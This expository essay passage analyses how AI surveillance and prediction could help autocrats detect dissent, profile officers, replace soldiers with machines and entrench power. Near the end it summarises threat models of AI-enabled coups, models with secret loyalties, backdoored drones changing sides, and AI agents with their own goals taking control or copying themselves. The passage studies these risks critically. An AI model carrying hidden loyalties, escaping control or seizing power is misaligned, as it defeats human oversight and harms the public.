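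Language models have made this kind of inference much cheaper. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, reports a study of more than 435,000 Facebook advertisements shown to 891 people. Language models that saw only the advertisements matched and sometimes exceeded human analysts at inferring personal traits, at less than a two-hundredth of the cost. The lead author says in CHOICE's *The ads you see reveal a lot about you* that the pattern of advertisements can carry signals about political preference. Political profiling is therefore possible in principle, but its results may be inaccurate.

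Imperfect guesses about individuals can still produce a good estimate for a whole population. Suppose 300,000 of a million people oppose the government, and a model is right about 80 percent of opponents and 80 percent of supporters. It will label 240,000 opponents correctly and 140,000 supporters wrongly, so more than a third of its list will be mistakes. But if the government knows the error rates, it can subtract the expected 20 percent of false labels from the 38 percent it sees, and divide by the difference between 80 and 20 percent:

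(0.38 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.30.

This recovers the true share of opponents, which is the kind of number the Shah lacked in 1978.

The calculation fails if people become more careful and the government doesn't notice. If the model now recognises only 60 percent of opponents, it will label 32 percent of the population as opponents, and the same formula will put the opposition at 20 percent. The government would think that a third of the opposition had disappeared, when people had only become better at hiding their views. It could catch the error with occasional anonymous list surveys, provided people trusted them.

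All these studies tested predictions against what people freely said about themselves, which is much harder to do in a dictatorship. They support the claim that behaviour and private writing can reveal some of what people hide, but the accuracy measured among unafraid Americans probably overstates how accurate a secret police force would be.

### Belief in all-seeing surveillance

Surveillance can deter people whom it would never have caught. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch any inmate at any moment. The inmates behave because they might be being watched. Similarly, a government that exaggerates what its AI can do can frighten people into obeying even when it can't monitor them.

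Suppose the police can identify 5 percent of the people at a protest, but the public believes the figure is 50 percent. Someone willing to accept a 20 percent risk will stay at home. If the public then learns the truth, everyone who would accept a risk between 5 and 50 percent may become willing to march at the same time. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that visible failures can have this effect, turning fear into anger, and that rulers will be unprepared because they mistook people's fearful silence for support.

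The argument is plausible, but it rests mainly on research on "algorithm aversion", which shows that people become less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Distrusting a health code is different from distrusting a recommendation, because a person with a red code still can't board the train. Henan is also a debatable example of failure, because the scandal showed both that officials were dishonest and that they could stop more than a thousand people from travelling without leaving the office. Some people may have become more afraid as a result. Iran's dress-code cameras are a better example, since women could see others defying them in the street.

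Using surveillance to frighten people also makes it harder to gather honest data. *Authoritarian Data Politics in Singapore* (2026) draws on earlier research to explain that censorship based on fear works only if people know about it, whereas quietly making information harder to find works even if they don't. Surveillance is probably similar. A government that wants to frighten people has to advertise its cameras and software, and people who believe the advertisements will be more careful about what they do and say.

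Surveillance can also regain a reputation that protests have damaged. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, notes that protests over land seizures, unpaid wages, pollution and corruption continue in China despite heavy digital control. The White Paper protests showed that people could even criticise the national leadership in a crowd. But the police visits that followed gave the protesters and their friends good reason to believe that the cameras work.

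## Whether prediction makes a regime harder to remove

Police visits and a fearsome reputation can get a government through one wave of protest, but they aren't enough to keep it in power for decades. Entrenchment is an increase in how long a regime or ruler can hold power against the will of those who would remove them. Prediction can cause entrenchment only if the government detects dissent early and acts on what it learns, its police and soldiers obey, and the people around the ruler stay united. AI could help a government meet each of these conditions, but some matter more than others.

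### How the links combine

An invented example shows how much a better forecast could achieve. When a serious threat arises, let *d* be the chance that the government detects it early, *a* the chance that it acts on the warning, and *e* the chance that the police carry out the arrests. The government then prevents the uprising with probability *dae*. If prevention fails, a crowd forms, and the security forces obey an order to clear it with probability *s*. Leaving the ruler's circle aside, the chance that the government falls is

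(1 − *dae*)(1 − *s*).

The first row below assumes that *d* is 50 percent, *a* is 80 percent, *e* is 90 percent and *s* is 60 percent. The second raises only *d*, to 100 percent. The third keeps *d* at 50 percent but raises *e* to 100 percent and *s* to 95 percent.

| | Uprisings prevented | Forces obey an order to clear the crowd | Government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 36% | 60% | 26% |
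| Perfect detection | 72% | 60% | 11% |
| Almost perfect obedience | 40% | 95% | 3% |

Perfect detection cuts the danger by more than half but can't cut it further, because officials still ignore some warnings and police still fail to make some arrests. The government needs obedience both to detain organisers and to clear the square, so obedience affects the result twice. The ranking would change if the forces in the third row obeyed less than about 81 percent of the time, because perfect detection would then help the government more.

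Software detects announced protests well and can follow a wave that has already started, but the first uprising in a quiet country is still very hard to predict. The Economist's *AI models are being used to predict conflict* (2026) reports that Corrado Scognamillo's crisis-risk team at the UN Development Programme finds only three public models useful, and only when strife is already under way. Scognamillo thinks the data often miss what sets off a crisis. For example, a change in how people see inequality may matter more than a rise in inequality itself.

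Whether officials act on a warning depends mostly on their incentives. Software can change these incentives a little, for example when Chinese cities track their grid workers by GPS. But a general who expects to keep his job under the next government has little reason to risk much for the current one, even if the forecast is good.

### How autocrats have lost power

Most autocrats who lose power by force lose it to people they know. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik counted how 303 authoritarian leaders left office between 1946 and 2008. His count excludes those who died naturally or left through an election, a vote by a ruling body or a hereditary succession.

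| How the leader lost office | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls any removal by insiders a coup d'état, even if no soldiers took part. His examples include Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964.

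The public played the main part in 62 of these exits, or about a fifth. A ruler with a 5 percent chance of removal each year, divided among the causes in the same proportions, would last 20 years on average. If surveillance ended all danger from the public, he would last about 25 years. Halving the danger from insiders instead would give him about 30, and doing both would give him about 44.

Mass protest and coups are connected. A large crowd can persuade insiders that the ruler will fall, and generals who already want him gone may be slow to disperse it. It can be hard to tell whether the protest or the insiders' disloyalty came first. In Dawson College's *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation* (2017), Erica Chenoweth, who studies civil resistance, questioned whether Egypt's crowds had really turned one part of the regime against another, as they seemed to have done. If protests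 trigger some coups, a ruler who prevents protest will also prevent those coups, so he may gain more than the figure of one-fifth suggests.

Svolik's count also ends before the Arab uprisings, and it covers leaders rather than regimes. The Soviet Communist Party stayed in power for 27 years after Khrushchev's colleagues removed him. A tool that protects a ruler from his colleagues could therefore lengthen his rule without prolonging the regime.

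### Watching officers and officials

Governments could turn the same profiling on the people best placed to stage a coup. If ten of 2,000 senior officers were plotting, a test that catches 99 percent of plotters and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would produce about 30 names, ten of them correct. Those 20 false alarms are far fewer than the 10,000 the same test would produce if used to find ten organisers among a million citizens. The ruler can also demand officers' phones and bank records, and can transfer 30 people without giving a reason.

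However, the ruler needs the goodwill of the 20 loyal officers on the list, and a plotter who has worked in intelligence may know what the software flags. It is also unclear how well profiling would work on generals, because the best-documented systems target ordinary citizens and known activists.

Svolik's theory suggests how surveillance could make a dictator harder to remove. A dictator's allies can stop him from taking their share of power only by threatening to remove him. They can still make that threat in what Svolik calls a contested autocracy, but an established autocrat has become too powerful for them to try. A dictator becomes established by getting away with several power grabs, which is easier if his allies doubt that a rebellion would succeed. Surveillance that made every private conversation risky would add to their doubts.

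Inner circles rarely overthrow established autocrats. Svolik points out that Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein and a popular uprising brought down Muammar Qaddafi. Uprisings probably make up a larger share of the threats that established autocrats face than of those facing autocrats in general, so tools for predicting protest would be more valuable to established autocrats.

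Surveillance could also divide the people at the top. Svolik argues that bodies such as China's Politburo Standing Committee reassure a leader's allies, because regular meetings and known rules help them see whether he is keeping his agreements with them. Software that only the leader controls would let him watch his allies without letting them watch him, and some might decide to act against him while they still could.

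The person who runs the software is also a danger to the ruler. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, who removed Tunisia's president in 1987, had run the country's security services.

### When soldiers refuse to fire

Romania's government fell in 1989 even though Nicolae Ceauşescu knew where the protesters were. Svolik recounts that Ceauşescu promised higher salaries when the crowd at his own rally turned on him, and ordered the security forces to disperse the crowd when that failed. Protests then spread across the country, and the army refused to continue using force. A better forecast might have persuaded Ceauşescu to cancel the rally, but no forecast could have helped him once the army refused.

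This dependence on armed men is very old. *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Origins of Military Dictatorships* (Svolik 2012) begins with the philosopher David Hume's observation that a despot could drive his subjects like animals but had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion".

For *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Chenoweth and Stephan (2008) compiled data on all known major resistance campaigns, violent and nonviolent, from 1900 to 2006. They argue that nonviolent campaigns are better at winning over a government's supporters, partly because an armed revolt gives the government an excuse for violence. Chenoweth adds in a Dawson College article that defections by the security forces greatly raised a nonviolent campaign's chances of success.

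Crowds may matter largely because they affect those forces. Chenoweth told the Belfer Center that numbers are important because they can provoke shifts in loyalty, citing Serbia in 2000, where security forces changed sides after Slobodan Milošević claimed to have won an election. If this is right, the formula above is wrong to treat early detection and obedience as independent. A government that keeps crowds small will seldom have to test whether its soldiers would shoot at a large one. In Leipzig in 1989, by contrast, the size of the crowd made local leaders unwilling to order violence.

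Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, describe the evidence that nonviolent campaigns increase defection as limited and mixed. They attribute this partly to measures that combine different kinds of disloyalty, even though a soldier who stays in barracks helps protesters much less than one who joins them. Defection can help a campaign succeed, but soldiers are also more likely to abandon a government that already seems to be losing, so some of the campaigns with defections would probably have succeeded without them.

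In January 2026, Iran's security forces obeyed orders and put down an uprising with the help of foreign militias. The militia members are unlikely to have had relatives in the crowd, and bringing in such fighters is an older way to reduce the risk that troops will refuse orders.

### Replacing soldiers with machines

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) explains how a government's need for soldiers and police protects the public. The government can't do too much harm to the communities its forces come from, because those forces could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Individual officers can also refuse particular orders. Automation could weaken both protections. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator who builds a totally loyal army and police force of drones and robots and uses them to suppress uprisings.

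Machines wouldn't have to replace every guard to make a ruler harder to remove. If he needs 900 of his 1,000 guards to clear a square and only 700 would obey, he can't do it. With drones that let 20 operators do the same job, he needs only 20 of those 700. The average guard's conscience then hardly matters, because the ruler can pick the most loyal.

Software has already had this effect on less violent kinds of repression. *Functionaries of Repression* points out that civilian administrators often join the public service to help local people, have no training in repression and usually gain nothing personally from it. They might be expected to delay carrying out repressive orders. But in Henan in 2022, five officials were enough to give 1,317 people false red health codes. Without the codes, stopping that many travellers would have taken far more clerks and police, some of whom might have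 let people through.

Killing or arresting a crowd is harder to automate than predicting unrest. In the well-documented cases, human beings have arrested or shot the people that software found. An automated force would also need people to maintain it and to supply fuel and spare parts, and they could go on strike or sabotage the machines.

A ruler who replaced his soldiers with drones would also face a new danger. Drones running the same software could all change sides at once, which soldiers seldom do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists several possible causes, including back doors, instructions hidden by insiders, and cyberattacks. It notes that cyberattacks are especially attractive to an enemy, who could take control of the weapons instead of just disabling them. Automation could therefore make a ruler safer from crowds but easier for a single well-placed insider to remove.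 Since insiders have been the greater threat, he might not benefit overall unless he can secure the software.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues, more fundamentally, that machines aren't loyal in the human sense. An AI agent doesn't care about the nation or the party, and a government can't frighten it with prison. It can also copy or move itself very quickly, and might break the law or undermine the regime.

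A ruler could reply that machines don't need to be loyal to him if they behave predictably, just as a prison door holds people in without loyalty to the warden. This is a good answer for simple machines under close control. It is weaker for AI agents that make their own decisions in untested situations, and those are the machines that could replace a police officer's judgment.

### Whether AI-backed rule could last indefinitely

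Well before today's AI, the economist Bryan Caplan considered how long a totalitarian government could last. In a summary of his work for Econlib (2005), he observed that the main totalitarian regimes had been short-lived. Hitler's lost a war after less than 13 years, and the Soviet Union and China became much less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. He asked whether totalitarianism is inherently short-lived or whether this was just luck.

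Caplan thought a regime could last only if each new leader remained committed to it. A regime with freer rivals has to let its future leaders learn from the outside world or fall behind, and what they learn may weaken their belief in the system. He concluded that the greatest technological danger was anything that solved this problem of succession, and the greatest political danger was a move towards world government. He estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand.

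In *AGI and Lock-In*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman describe how a regime might solve the problem of succession with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the mental work people do. The regime could store a detailed record of its goals in many copies, so that an error in one could be corrected from the others. It could then leave AGI systems to pursue those goals, so no successor would have to believe in them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that such an institution could last for millions of years if it had no serious outside rivals.

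That condition is demanding, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests how a country might meet it. If AI makes growth faster and faster, a small lead becomes proportionally larger even when every country is on the same path. If economies double in eight years, then in four, two and one, a country one year ahead of its rival would start with an economy about 9 percent larger and end with one twice as large. With ordinary exponential growth, its lead would stay at 9 percent. The argument assumes that rivals can't catch up by copying or stealing the leader's technology, which they would have strong reasons to try.

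Someone would also have to take control first. In *AI-enabled coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a very small group seize power, because plotters would no longer need many people to cooperate. They worry about AI systems that are openly loyal to a head of state or company boss, systems whose makers have given them secret loyalties, and a few people having sole access to AI much more powerful than everyone else's. One online commenter on their work pointed out that such plotters would have to trust the AI with power and couldn't easily use people to keep it in check. An AI with goals of its own could then take control from them.

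Anastasopoulos and Lian make the best case for doubting that AI can give rulers lasting control. They argue that false alarms, evasion and distorted reports lead to "threshold whiplash", in which a government tightens its controls until its mistakes provoke people, then suddenly loosens them, as China did with its covid rules in December 2022. They think AI may help rulers find individuals while making them worse at noticing broad changes in society.

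This is a serious objection to the idea that prediction alone can keep a regime in power. But a government can survive abrupt reversals, as China's did. People who fear permanent rule also worry mostly about a different technology, an obedient machine army. A ruler who had one would not need to know who was planning a protest, since he could defeat whatever crowd appeared. The killings in Iran support Anastasopoulos and Lian's doubts about forecasting, but they also suggest how dangerous automating the violence would be.

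Much therefore depends on whether machines can replace the people who now have to obey, and on whether rival countries remain strong enough to compete. Nobody has good evidence on either question for AI far more capable than today's. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, takes the possibility seriously but puts the risk below 1 percent. This and Caplan's 5 percent are both rough guesses. Caplan allowed a thousand years for such a government to appear, so the two estimates may be closer than they look.

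### What restraints can reach

Some forecasters hold back information that a government could use against protesters. Christopher Rauh told DW that ConflictForecast doesn't publish its protest forecasts because protests can be "a healthy expression of democracy" and somebody could use the forecasts for a crackdown. The International Organisation for Migration, a UN body, did publish its forecast of how many people drought, floods and fighting would displace in Somalia, but with less geographical detail, The Economist reports. An aid agency can plan a budget from a total for a large area, but that total is of little use to someone looking for a particular community.

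This caution makes sense because, as Scognamillo explains, a prediction of unrest, right or wrong, may tempt a government to crack down early and may draw unwelcome attention to vulnerable people. Withholding forecasts is most useful against governments that can't make their own. A state with informers and intercepted messages already has better data than ConflictForecast. Withholding forecasts also deprives citizens of information that might have shown them how many others were discontented.

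Export controls can limit what a government buys. ASPI's *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* recommends that democracies restrict exports of surveillance technology and require companies to check their supply chains for human rights risks. Limits on advanced chips seem to have slowed Geedge's attempts to build predictive models. But controls don't remove equipment a government already has or models it has already downloaded. They also don't bind sellers in countries that refuse to take part, which is how Geedge could take over from Sandvine in Pakistan.

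Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict, solely from a profile or an assessment of someone's personality, whether that person will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human judgment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban doesn't generally cover a forecast of unrest in a district, because it concerns predictions about individuals. It also may not cover a score for how likely someone is to attend a lawful march, since attending one isn't a crime.

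The Act also has a much larger gap, which is that it exempts systems governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A government that wants to monitor dissidents can easily describe them as a threat to national security. Anastasopoulos and Lian call the Act "a notable step", but most of the governments they worry about are outside the EU, and they want cooperation well beyond Europe.

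Privacy-protecting design can make profiling harder whatever the law allows. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) recommends techniques such as differential privacy, which adds a small random error to published results. An error of ten or twenty people would hardly change a count of 300,000 government opponents, but it would hide whether any particular person was among them. Officials could still learn how discontented the country was without learning whom to arrest, and that knowledge might encourage them to make concessions.

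However, this protection depends on the organisation that holds the data wanting it. Barez and colleagues find that public-sector AI systems almost never come with such safeguards switched on, and a government that collects the raw data itself can leave them off. Privacy-protecting design is therefore most useful in services that the government doesn't control, such as encrypted messaging apps, and when it is applied before the data reach the state.

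Pressure from abroad usually depends on abuse that outsiders can observe. Anastasopoulos and Lian therefore argue that human rights bodies need to monitor repression that happens before any protest. Such monitoring would make detaining people in advance a less attractive way to avoid sanctions, but these detentions are harder to document than shootings.

Rules about forecasting would not affect older tools. Damini Satija, who directs Amnesty International's technology programme, told DW that the organisation is most concerned about what existing systems can do. Some activists already stay away from protests because they expect cameras to identify them.

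### The same tools in democracies

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems, including American number-plate readers, British face-recognition vans, Xinjiang's IJOP and Russia's Sfera. They found that the same features make abuse possible in democracies and dictatorships, in different combinations, although they had expected the features to differ greatly. Governments reused administrative records for policing, rules failed to deter misuse, systems recorded traits that identify vulnerable groups, and staff often failed to carry out the checks meant to catch mistakes.

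Oversight failed in two main ways. Systems that security or military bodies controlled centrally often faced no formal scrutiny. Where many agencies and companies shared a system, each could treat the system's failings as someone else's responsibility.

Sania and colleagues selected systems that already belonged to categories such as surveillance and predictive policing and had enough public documentation in English, so their study can't show how common these features are. The same feature may also do much less harm in a country where a wrongly accused person can go to court. But courts and newspapers can challenge only what they know about, so they offer weak protection against secret security systems.

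Democracies are also building tools to forecast unrest. The Economist describes a "prediction hub" at the University of the German Armed Forces in Munich, meant to give the defence ministry early warning. The hub is adding software that analyses images for clues such as how protesters gather, hold their ground and disperse. If the ministry uses it only for defence, the AI Act's exemption would apply.

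The greatest danger in a democracy is probably an elected leader who refuses to leave office. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls this a "self-coup" and includes it among the risks of an AI-controlled military. Such a leader needs soldiers and officials to follow unlawful orders, and their refusal is one of the last protections if courts and elections fail. Replacing them with machines removes this protection unless the machines can also refuse unlawful orders.

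Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want AI developers to build systems that won't assist a coup. They also want governments to require military AI to obey the law rather than any one person. A dictator who trains his own models could ignore such rules. The rules would be more useful in a democracy that adopted them early, while its courts and legislature could still inspect the systems and punish anyone who tampered with them.
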